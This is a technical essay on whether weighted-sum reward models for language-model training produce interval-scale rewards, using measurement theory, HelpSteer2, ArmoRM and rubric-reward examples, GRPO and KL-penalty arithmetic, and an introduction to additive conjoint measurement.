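# Whether Multi-Attribute Reward Models Have Interval-Scale Outputs Because They Are Additive

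## Reward models that add attribute scores, and the argument for an interval scale

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should reflect how good people would find that response. Most reward models are language models with a new output layer. Training a chatbot takes far more judgements than human raters can supply, so developers use a reward model to predict what the raters would say. For this reason, Lambert describes reward models as proxy objectives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

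Many reward models score a response on several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, and then add the scores with weights. The sum puts responses in order, but it is less clear whether the sizes of the differences between sums mean anything. If three responses score 5, 6 and 8, the second step in quality may be twice the size of the first, or the numbers may show only which response is better. Measurement theory, the study of when numbers can represent qualities such as warmth or preference, contains a theorem that seems to apply. Under testable conditions, an order over combinations of attributes is enough to fix an additive scale on which the sizes of differences have meaning. Whether the theorem covers reward models depends on how people judge responses as well as on how engineers build the models.

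### How reward models learn, and what they are for

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) divides into three stages. Developers collect people's preferences between responses, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards.

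For the fitting stage most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the reward of response A to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])).

Put differently, the log odds of preferring A equal the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 0 gives even chances, a difference of 1 gives A about a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Training lowers the average of −log P over the choices that people actually made, which pushes the reward of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. Only differences between responses to the same prompt enter the formula. A developer could therefore add any amount f(x) to every reward for prompt x and leave all the predicted choices as they were, a point that Wang, Dong and colleagues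 (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, hold against rewards of this kind: a 4 on one prompt need not beat a 2 on another. (The formula also gives differences a meaning of its own, as log odds. That is a separate route to an interval scale and owes nothing to attributes.)

The other way to train a reward model starts from ratings. Raters give each response a mark on each attribute, and the model learns to predict the marks using k regression heads, one for each of the k attributes. Each head is a linear layer that reads the language model's internal state at the end of the response and outputs one number. Training minimises the squared difference between these outputs and the raters' marks. Wang, Xiong and colleagues prefer ratings because comparisons lose information. Once a developer has turned ratings into choices, a pair rated 1 and 5 looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. That is a fair complaint,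 but it assumes that the gap between 1 and 5 carried information about the size of the difference. Training with squared error also assumes that the marks are equally spaced, because it penalises predicting 1 for a response marked 0 exactly as much as predicting 4 for one marked 3.

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train both a Bradley–Terry head and a set of attribute heads on one shared internal state. One version of their reward is the mean of the attribute heads' outputs, a weighted sum with equal weights.

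Developers can use a reward model to choose the highest-reward response from n responses sampled for a prompt, a method called best-of-n. They can also use it to train the language model, for instance with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which raises the average reward of the model's responses while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, but an average also depends on the size of the differences between them.

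### The weighted sum in three forms

HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, is the clearest case. Wang, Dong and colleagues had about 1,000 annotators rate 21,362 responses, two for each of 10,681 prompts, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and each attribute has five levels, from 0 to 4. The guidelines describe every level in words. On correctness, 4 means completely correct with no necessary detail missing, 2 means a mix of correct and incorrect information, and 0 means completely incorrect. The team call these marks "ordinal scores", but they measured agreement between annotators with quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic penalises disagreements by the square of the numerical gap, so it already treats the levels as evenly spaced.

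They then trained reward models with five regression heads, one per attribute, and combined three of the heads into what they call a goodness score:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

The weights came from a search for those that best separated the chosen from the rejected responses in RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. For their own RewardBench entry, the team kept the same three weights in their 70-billion-parameter model and added two terms, +0.55 × complexity and −0.4 × verbosity. Their 340-billion-parameter model used different weights, including 0.74 for correctness and −0.33 for verbosity.

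An example from the annotation guidelines shows the arithmetic. The prompt gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. One response is simply "No". The guidelines rate it 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, so its goodness score is 0.65 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.45 × 4 = 2.6 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 7.6. The other response gives the same answer in a full sentence, and loses one point of helpfulness. The table adds a third response, the wrong answer "Yes", with ratings invented for the purpose. (In training, the heads' predictions take the place of the human ratings, so real inputs are rarely whole numbers.)

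| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Three-term score | Five-term score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7.60 | 7.60 |
| "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6.95 | 6.70 |
| "Yes" (invented) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

Both scores put the three responses in the same order, but the relative sizes of the gaps differ. The drop from the second response to the third is about 7.9 times the drop from the first to the second on the three-term score (5.15 against 0.65), and about 5.4 times on the five-term score (4.90 against 0.90).

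ArmoRM, the reward model of Wang, Xiong and colleagues, has 19 heads instead of five. The ratings used to train them come from eight datasets, with some ratings by human annotators and others by GPT-4. The rating scales differed. HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, used 0 to 4, another dataset used 1 to 10, and a safety dataset used only true and false. The team rescaled each one linearly to run from 0 to 1. They also thought fixed weights were too rigid, because safety should have a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer but hardly matters for a mathematics problem. They therefore added a small network, the gate, which takes the prompt as input and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. They trained the gate on pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry loss while holding the heads fixed.

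Most of the heads gave higher scores to more verbose responses, and because the gate's weights can't be negative, the total would have had the same bias. The model therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity head's score from each head's score, chosen so that the corrected score is uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. The reward is the sum of these corrected scores, weighted by the gate. For any one prompt, this is still a weighted sum of the original head scores, because the gate's weights don't depend on the response. The corrections only lower the weight on verbosity, possibly below zero. But the weights change from prompt to prompt, so a difference in reward on one prompt can weight the attributes differently from a difference of the same size on another.

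By 2026 the common form of the weighted sum had become the rubric reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric as a set of written criteria for a prompt, and its reward as the sum of the criterion scores, each times its weight. A second language model, the judge, supplies the scores. The version that later work builds on comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Their judge decides for each criterion whether the response satisfies it, c = 1 or c = 0, and the reward is

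r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ).

Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and labelled each one. The researchers set the weight for each label by hand: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall", a mistake that the response should avoid. These weights imply exact trade-offs. For example, a response that misses one essential criterion gets the same reward as one that misses an important and an optional criterion, if their results on all other criteria are the same, because 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0.

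Later papers vary how the reward is calculated. In *RAR²* (2026), by Tencent's Hunyuan team and university collaborators, the judge gives several verdicts on each criterion and their average goes into the sum, so a criterion's score can fall between 0 and 1. Criteria can also have negative weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses negative weights too, and limits the total to between 0 and 1. All responses with sums below 0 therefore get the same reward, so the output doesn't preserve even the order of those sums. The same paper also states the sum's central property, which is that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. In its clinical example, a correct decision about urgency can earn the same credit as a reminder to stay hydrated.

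*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes adding scores as the most common choice, and Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call linear aggregation the default. But Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score, with no explicit sum. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality instead of adding assigned points.

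Fan and colleagues also found that the written weights can be a poor guide to how much each criterion affects the total. Their judge scores a response on a criterion by the log of the ratio of its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". For each criterion, they measured the gain, which is the average score of responses that truly satisfy it minus the average score of those that do not. With the language model Mistral-7B as judge, the gain averaged about 22 across criteria, with a standard deviation of about 9.3. Satisfying a criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above the mean therefore raises the total, on average, about two and a half times as much as satisfying one whose gain is one standard deviation below it, even if the rubric weights them equally. A criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight multiplied by its gain, so any claim that the weights match people's trade-offs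 has to be about the effective weights.

### Ordinal and interval scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the rescalings they allow. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), his reasoning was that lengths in inches and in centimetres represent the same facts equally well, so a statistic should be trusted only if it still holds when one legitimate set of numbers is replaced by another. Under the definitions in Narens (1981), any order-preserving transformation of an ordinal scale yields another proper assignment of numbers. On an interval scale, only positive affine transformations do, r → ar + b with a > 0, which can change the unit and move the zero.

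Temperature is the standard example of an interval scale. Three days at 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are at 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. It makes no sense to call the second day twice as warm as the first, because 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. The second rise, however, is twice the first on both scales (20 against 10 degrees Celsius, 36 against 18 degrees Fahrenheit). Differences have meaning on an interval scale in the sense that their ratios stay the same under such a conversion. (The Kelvin scale also has a natural zero, so it allows ratios of the temperatures themselves.) If people could only tell which of two days was warmer, squaring the Celsius figures to get 100, 400 and 1,600 would give an equally good record, but the second rise would then be four times the first. Mineral hardness, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists as an ordinal scale, likewise records only order.

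The three-term and five-term scores in the HelpSteer2 table put the three responses in the same order, so they are equally good for those responses if the rewards form an ordinal scale. If the rewards form an interval scale, at most one of the two scores can be right, because no change of zero and unit turns a ratio of 7.9 into one of 5.4. In its own PPO training, NVIDIA subtracted the mean goodness score of the HelpSteer2 responses and divided by the standard deviation. This step is a positive affine transformation, so it is harmless whether the scale is ordinal or interval.

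### The argument

People often justify representing preferences as one number by citing John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem about choices between gambles. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists the theorem's conditions and judges that essentially none of them hold in practice, partly because preferences are "multidimensional, squashed into one number". The argument from additivity, set out below, instead uses these multiple dimensions to support the claim of an interval scale.

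1. For a fixed prompt, people's preferences between responses depend only on the levels of the attributes.
2. Levels of different attributes can occur together freely enough.
3. The preferences meet certain independence conditions.
4. By a theorem, one can then give the levels values whose sums reproduce the preference order, and the order fixes these values up to zero and unit.
5. The reward model's weighted head scores are those values.

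So differences between the model's outputs have meaning.

A level is a particular degree of an attribute, such as correctness 3. The opening premise requires that people be indifferent between two responses to the same prompt whenever all their levels match. HelpSteer2's guidelines suggest a problem with this premise. Annotators also had to mark each response as safe or unsafe, but that mark is not among the five attributes, so two responses could match on all five even if only one recommends something dangerous. Adding safety to the list would fix this, but the other premises would then have to cover a longer list. The reason for restricting the premise to a fixed prompt comes from ArmoRM. If safety matters more on some prompts than on others, no single set of values will work for all of them. The restriction also means that the conclusion, even if true, lets us compare differences only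 among responses to the same prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues also claim that regression rewards are comparable across prompts, which would need separate support.

Premise 2 concerns which combinations of attribute levels are available. Learning how people trade correctness against verbosity requires responses that are correct and terse, correct and wordy, wrong and terse, and wrong and wordy, preferably with many levels in between. When there are few levels, different values can produce the same order. For example, a rubric with two yes-or-no criteria weighted 2 and 1 ranks responses that satisfy both criteria first, then those that satisfy only the heavier one, then only the lighter one, then neither. Weights of 3 and 1 give the same order, but make the heavier criterion worth three times the lighter one instead of twice.

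The independence conditions are the most important, and every additive scale requires them. One of them, preferential independence, requires that preferences over some attributes not depend on the levels at which the others are held fixed. If people prefer a longer response when the content is right and a shorter one when it is wrong, the condition fails for verbosity. With only two attributes, a further condition, double cancellation, applies to three-by-three tables of levels. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019), which uses the same mathematics for social choice, notes that separability, a condition of this type, is necessary for an additive representation whatever else one assumes. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) counts the additive model among the simplest and most used in its field but calls its assumption strong, because it rules out any interaction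 between attributes.

Given the first three premises, the fourth is mathematics. The theorem, a version of which the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1959, supplies a function for each attribute, v₁ to vₙ, such that people weakly prefer response y to response z exactly when

v₁(y₁) + … + vₙ(yₙ) ≥ v₁(z₁) + … + vₙ(zₙ),

where y₁ is the level of y on the first attribute, and so on. The freedom that remains is small. In the proof in *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (2016), one picks a zero level on every attribute and one further level, on a single attribute, to serve as the unit. Everything else then follows from the order. The sums therefore form an interval scale, although nobody asked people how much better one response was than another. The sizes come from trade-offs: if one step up in correctness exactly makes up for a given loss of coherence,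 the two changes must have equal value.

The argument is about people until premise 5, which brings in the reward model and requires much more of it than adding attribute scores. In the goodness score, correctness levels 0 to 4 contribute 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2. If people's preferences fix those values, then going from completely incorrect to mostly wrong is worth exactly as much to people as going from mostly accurate to completely correct. The theorem doesn't require equal steps, since v may rise steeply at one end and flatten at the other. The score also implies that a step of correctness is worth 0.8/0.65, or about 1.23, steps of helpfulness, and premise 5 requires people to trade at that rate too. For Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, it would require an essential criterion to be worth 1.0/0.7, or about 1.43, important ones. If people trade at other rates, their preferences may still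 have an interval scale, but the model's outputs do not lie on it.

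## Which uses of a reward need more than an order

Whether an interval scale matters depends on how developers use the rewards. By Stevens's reasoning about inches and centimetres, a statement about scores is meaningful, in the technical sense, if no allowed rescaling changes whether it is true. "Response A has a higher reward than response B" stays true under every order-preserving rescaling, so it is meaningful even on an ordinal scale. "A beats B by more than B beats C" is guaranteed to stay true only under positive affine transformations, so it needs an interval scale. "A's reward is twice B's" is not meaningful on either scale, for the same reason that "twice as warm" is not.

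Comparing average rewards, like comparing differences, requires an interval scale. Suppose one language model always gives a response with reward 1, and another gives responses with rewards 0 and 3 equally often. The second model has the higher average, 1.5 against 1. Lowering the 3 to 1.5 keeps all the responses in order, but the second model's average falls to 0.75, below the first model's. A positive affine transformation can't reverse the comparison this way, because it turns averages m and n into am + b and an + b, where a is positive. People who say that training raised the average reward are therefore treating the reward as an interval scale, whether or not they mean to.

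### Picking a winner

Best-of-n needs only an order, and so does one of the training methods in the HelpSteer2 paper. Wang, Dong and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts. For further training, they used the response with the highest goodness score as the chosen response and the one with the lowest as the rejected response, ignoring the size of the gap between the scores.

Benchmark accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which the reward model must find the one correct response among four. To check whether such accuracy predicts success at best-of-n, 113 reward models chose among 16 responses per prompt on a range of tasks, and their average results correlated with their benchmark scores at 0.87. One of the benchmark's six parts also uses the size of the gaps between scores. Its questions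 have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and it gives credit when the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 5, "green" 4 and "brown" 2, the right answers lead by at least 2 and differ by only 1. If "brown" scored 3.5 instead, the order would be the same, but the smallest lead would be 0.5, which is less than the spread.

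Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to get the order of responses right. They reason that developers use a reward model to find better responses, so learning the true reward up to a monotonic transformation is enough. Such a transformation may spoil the predicted probabilities of people's choices but "won't affect optimization results". On this view, an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response will win its comparison can replace the Bradley–Terry model. They say order is enough for optimisation by sampling, such as best-of-n, and for the contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a situation and picks one action. They are right about both, because the best choice for a prompt is whichever response has the highest reward.

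Best-of-n doesn't need an interval scale for the total reward, but a multi-attribute model computes that total by adding its heads' scores, which assumes that the spacing between those scores is meaningful. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) gives an example in which two responses are compared on two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, by how often people would prefer each response to a reference response. The first response wins 90% of the time on both properties. The second wins 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. If each property's reward is the log odds of winning, the totals are equal, at about 4.39. If it is the log of the probability of winning, the first response has the higher total, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 is only about 0.45. Switching from log odds to log probability preserves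 the order on each property but breaks the tie between the sums. A developer who knows only the order of the levels on each attribute therefore can't work out which response has the highest weighted sum.

### Group-normalised policy gradients

Training uses rewards differently. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO, the language model under training writes a group of G responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. Each response then gets an advantage,

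Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. An update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and pushes harder the larger the advantage is.

Replacing every reward r by ar + b, with a > 0, leaves the advantages unchanged, because subtracting the mean removes b and dividing by the standard deviation cancels a. Other order-preserving rescalings can change them. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.82, which gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the same three responses score 0, 1 and 10, the mean is 3.67, the standard deviation is 4.50, and the advantages become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41. The middle response's advantage has fallen from 0 to −0.59, so training now discourages it almost three quarters as strongly as the worst response.

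The choice of score matters less for the three HelpSteer2 responses about the pop song. The three-term score gives "No", the full sentence and "Yes" advantages of 0.83, 0.58 and −1.41, and the five-term score gives 0.88, 0.52 and −1.40. The full sentence's advantage differs by only about 10% between the two scores.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, draw the opposite moral from this sensitivity. Reward models learn from comparisons, they argue, so they are more reliable about which response is better than about how much better it is, and training should use the ranks alone. Their method gives the best response in a group an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly in between:

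Aᵢ = 2 − (rank of i − 1) × 4 / (G − 1).

No order-preserving rescaling can affect this. But the update still needs sizes, and the equal spacing between ranks is the developers' choice rather than something the reward model learned. In the pop song example, the correct full sentence would get an advantage of 0 only because it came second of three.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, with eight responses per group, and had GPT-5 compare the results with those of GRPO after the same number of steps. For the largest model, the rank-based version won between 52% and 61% of comparisons on summarisation and between 46% and 59% on chat. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. Some of this improvement may have nothing to do with ranks. By the paper's calculation, the rank-based advantages are larger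 on average, and with eight responses the expected squared size of the random part of the gradient is about 1.7 times that of GRPO. The rank-based method therefore moves faster per step, and comparing the methods after equal numbers of steps doesn't correct for this. Discarding the magnitudes from these particular reward models did little visible harm, so it is hard to argue that they were of great value, but this doesn't show whether people's preferences have magnitudes.

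Two other 2026 papers give similar reasons for using ranks. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) bases advantages on within-group rankings because reward models' scores vary too much in level and range, and *G3PO* (2026) describes preference-trained reward models as better at picking out superior responses than at assigning each one a specific reward. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) instead widens the gaps between scores with an order-preserving transformation, which would be pointless if order were enough for training. It proves, for a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed group of responses, that the gap between two advantages controls how far one update separates the two responses.

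The spacing of rewards also affects how fast training goes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the variance of the reward over the responses that a language model is likely to write. They proved that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the bound ten times as long. Accuracy puts no limit on this. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still score the likely responses so close together that training takes arbitrarily long, while a far less accurate one succeeds sooner. (Multiplying all rewards by a constant also changes the variance, so the researchers normalised the rewards in their experiments to compare separation between responses and not just units.)

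Training needs some spacing between rewards, but the spacing that gets the fastest results need not match anyone's strength of preference. Razin and colleagues also found that a substitute reward model can train a language model better than the ground truth reward if the substitute has higher variance.

Benchmark results support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models and found that once a reward model was reasonably good, its benchmark accuracy did little to predict the outcome of training. Models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar results. They describe accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for successful training. However, the largest failures occurred when the reward model and the language model being trained had different base models, which is not a problem with the reward's measurement scale.

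### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point, the reference model, the training objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use a known solution to this problem. The best policy gives response y to prompt x with probability

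π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing this expression for response A by the one for response B removes Z(x) and leaves

π(A | x) / π(B | x) = [π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x)] × exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B))/β).

Only the difference between the two rewards appears, so adding f(x) to every reward for a prompt does not change the best policy. Multiplying all rewards by a does change it, unless the developer also multiplies β by a to keep the ratio of reward to β the same. Since developers choose β by trial (HelpSteer2 tried five values for PPO), the common unit of the rewards makes no practical difference. But no choice of β can undo a rescaling that changes the ratios of reward differences, as the table shows for three responses that the reference model gives equally often.

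| Rewards | β | Worst response | Middle response | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 100, 101, 102 | 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 0, 10, 20 | 10 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 0, 1, 10 | 1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0, 1, 10 | 6.88 | 15.5% | 18.0% | 66.5% |

In the last row, β is set so that the best response has the same share as before. The other two are then nearly equally common, although the middle one used to be 2.7 times as common as the worst. Sun and colleagues' argument fails here because, with a penalty of any ordinary size, the best policy is a mixture whose proportions depend on the differences between rewards. As β shrinks towards zero, the best policy puts nearly all its probability on the top response, and order is again enough.

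Wang, Nagpal and colleagues show that two rewards can rank all responses identically and still have different effects in training. Suppose people prefer one response to a good reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With log odds as the reward and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10. With the log of the probability as the reward, the factor is 1.01. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues prefer the log of the probability, because someone who already has a good answer would hardly notice the improvement, and because a learned reward model probably can't tell the two responses apart. When they trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless, the sum of transformed rewards gave better results than the sum of raw ones at every strength of penalty. Their argument depends on how much better one response is than another,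 which an ordinal scale doesn't represent.

### Comparisons across prompts

So far every comparison has been between responses to the same prompt. If the argument from additivity succeeds for each prompt separately, it fixes the rewards for prompt x up to a choice of zero b(x) and unit a(x), but it doesn't show that any two prompts share a zero or a unit. The zero of a Bradley–Terry reward can vary from prompt to prompt, and ArmoRM's gate may make the unit vary.

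Shifting the rewards or changing their unit from one prompt to another doesn't affect best-of-n or GRPO's advantages, because they work within one prompt. Penalised training is unaffected by the shift but not by the change of unit. If the same improvement earns twice as much reward on one prompt as on another, a single penalty weight β restrains the language model half as strongly on the first prompt.

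Averages over prompts need more care. If a new model gains 1 point of reward on one prompt and loses 2 on another, the average change is −0.5. Tripling all rewards on the first prompt turns this into an average gain of 0.5, although each prompt's interval scale is still valid. Adding a constant to all rewards on one prompt leaves the average change the same, because it affects the old and new models equally. Such a shift does matter when rewards are compared across prompts, for example if someone claims that a model does better on legal questions than on medical ones, or discards every response below a fixed score. It also matters when the reward is transformed nonlinearly, so Wang, Nagpal and colleagues first subtract the reward of a reference response for each prompt. For helpfulness, they estimate this reference reward as the 85th percentile of the rewards of 64 sampled responses.

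Wang, Dong and colleagues claim that reward models trained on ratings avoid this problem, so that a 4 on one prompt does beat a 2 on another. They have a point, since annotators apply the same written descriptions of the levels to every prompt, which gives the scores a shared reference that comparisons within a prompt can't supply. But the claim that 4 beats 2 is only about order. Averaging also requires that a step from 2 to 3 be worth the same on every prompt, and shared descriptions don't guarantee this. The annotation procedure gives some reason for doubt, too. Annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, partly so that a much better response would get a much higher rating. If this worked, a response's rating may depend somewhat on which response it was paired with.

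Sun and colleagues propose asking people to compare responses to different prompts directly. Such comparisons suit their condition that the learned reward must order any two prompt–response pairs correctly, whether or not they share a prompt, which is more than best-of-n needs. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about how quality varies, these comparisons make annotations more accurate, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality and are easier to tell apart. This approach assumes that people can sensibly judge whether a recipe serves one user better than a proof serves another.

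In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) measured how wrong scores can be across prompts even when they rank the responses to each prompt correctly. They audited language models used as judges, the kind of system that supplies the scores in a rubric reward. The human ratings came from a survey in which US workers rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale. On this scale, 1 means the response needs complete rework and 7 means it is just good enough to use without edits. The audit compared 33 judge configurations, built on six model families, with 4,501 of these ratings. Each task had about five responses.

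The paper separates three kinds of agreement with the workers. Ordinal validity is agreement on which of two responses to a task is better. Cardinal validity is agreement on the level and spread of the scores, and aggregate validity is agreement on the averages for tasks and occupations. In the paper's example, a worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order agrees perfectly, but the worker finds three summaries usable and the judge finds none. In general, applying a different positive affine transformation to each task's scores can move the task averages anywhere without changing any ranking within a task. These transformations also preserve ratios of differences within a task, so a separate interval scale for each task doesn't fix the task averages any more than an order does.

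The real judges nearly illustrated this. In the table, pair accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge orders the same way as the workers. Ties count as half, so chance is 0.5.

| Judge | Pair accuracy | Average score minus workers' average | Share of responses rated 7 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one response at a time | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, one response at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | about 90% |
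| GPT-OSS-120B, one response at a time | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, all responses together, with examples | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| Workers | – | 0 | 61.1% |

Opus and the fine-tuned Qwen model order responses equally well, but their average scores are 4.4 points apart. Getting the average right isn't enough either, because GPT-OSS's scores cluster near the threshold, so it accepts far too many responses. Better ordering can also come with worse averages. When the fine-tuned Qwen judge saw a task's responses together, along with rated examples, its pair accuracy rose from 0.596 to 0.658, but the correlation between its task averages and the workers' fell from 0.215 to 0.096. The same pattern appeared on separate data, under criteria the researchers had fixed in advance.

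Only one worker rated each response, so a disagreement over a single response could be the worker's error, although random errors would not shift the average by three points. The ordering was also weak in absolute terms, since most of the judges had a lower pair accuracy than a simple word-frequency model, which reached 0.643. The acceptance shares don't test for an interval scale, because counting the responses rated 7 or higher requires only that a 7 from the judge mean the same as a 7 from the workers. Averages do assume equal steps between ratings, which Lyu and Thompson explicitly don't claim for the nine-point scale.

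If a judge shifted or stretched the rubric rewards for all the responses to one prompt, GRPO would cancel the change, but it could still affect the result when a developer averages the same judge's scores over many prompts to report progress.

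## How an order over combinations can fix an interval scale

Penalised training and average rewards depend on the sizes of differences in reward, but people who compare responses supply only an order. We can get sizes from an order because each response combines levels of several attributes, so a loss on one can offset a gain on another.

By the 1940s, a number of physicists had concluded that psychologists had no adequate basis for measurement. We can measure length by laying rods end to end, so a rod that matches three copies of a unit rod has length 3. According to Luce and Suppes in *Representational Measurement Theory*, the physicist Norman Campbell argued that all fundamental measurement needs an operation of this kind and that psychology has none. Preferences, for example, cannot be laid end to end. Debreu circulated an answer, *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, in 1959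 and published it in 1960. Luce and Suppes say he wanted to show economists that indifference curves are enough to construct an interval scale of utility. The psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently reached the same result by algebra in 1964. Their method, now known as additive conjoint measurement, uses a step on one attribute to measure steps on another.

### Equal steps from equal trade-offs

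Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a document that makes 20 main points. Correctness is the number of points the summary gets right, and concision increases as the summary gets shorter. A single rater judges all the summaries. We assume we can vary either attribute without changing the other, though real responses may not allow this. We write (c, b) for a summary with correctness c and concision b, and ∼ for "exactly as good as".

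We start with c₀ = 10 points right and use the cut from b₀ = 400 words to b₁ = 300 words as the unit of measurement. The answers below are invented.

1. Find c₁ such that (c₁, b₀) ∼ (c₀, b₁). A 300-word summary has 10 points right. How many would a 400-word summary need to be exactly as good? The rater says 12.
2. Find c₂ such that (c₂, b₀) ∼ (c₁, b₁). The 300-word summary now has 12 points right, and the rater says that a 400-word summary would need 15.
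3. Find c₃ such that (c₃, b₀) ∼ (c₂, b₁). The rater says 19.

If the rater's preferences have an additive representation, with values v for correctness and u for concision, then the first two answers mean that

v(c₁) + u(b₀) = v(c₀) + u(b₁), so v(c₁) − v(c₀) = u(b₁) − u(b₀),

v(c₂) + u(b₀) = v(c₁) + u(b₁), so v(c₂) − v(c₁) = u(b₁) − u(b₀).

The right-hand sides are the same, so the two steps in correctness are equal, each making up for the same 100 words. If we set v(10) = 0 and v(12) = 1, then v(15) = 2 and v(19) = 3. The first step takes two extra points, the second three and the third four, so each further point is worth less than the one before. A reward that gave every correct point the same value would still rank 400-word summaries correctly, but it would get the sizes of the differences wrong.

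A series of levels equally spaced in value, like 10, 12, 15, 19, is called a standard sequence. In *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026) use questions of the same form, which decision analysts call matching questions. They give the example of asking what price would make an electric car with a range of 400 km exactly as attractive as one that has a range of 200 km and costs €30,000. Such questions are hard to answer well. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot observe that people are less sure about indifference than about preference, that the options are often imaginary, and that errors spread. In the summary example, a mistake in placing c₁ would also move c₂ and c₃. Bouyssou and Pirlot add that analysts seldom use the method in practice. The method is important because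 it shows where the sizes of the differences in value come from.

### Checking with a second yardstick

We can measure concision in the same way, using the step in correctness from 10 to 12 points. We find b₂ such that (c₀, b₂) ∼ (c₁, b₁). If the rater says that a 220-word summary with 10 points right matches a 300-word summary with 12 right, then the cut from 300 to 220 words is worth one unit, the same as the cut from 400 to 300. Adding the values gives this table.

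| | 400 words (b₀) | 300 words (b₁) | 220 words (b₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 right (c₀) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 right (c₁) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
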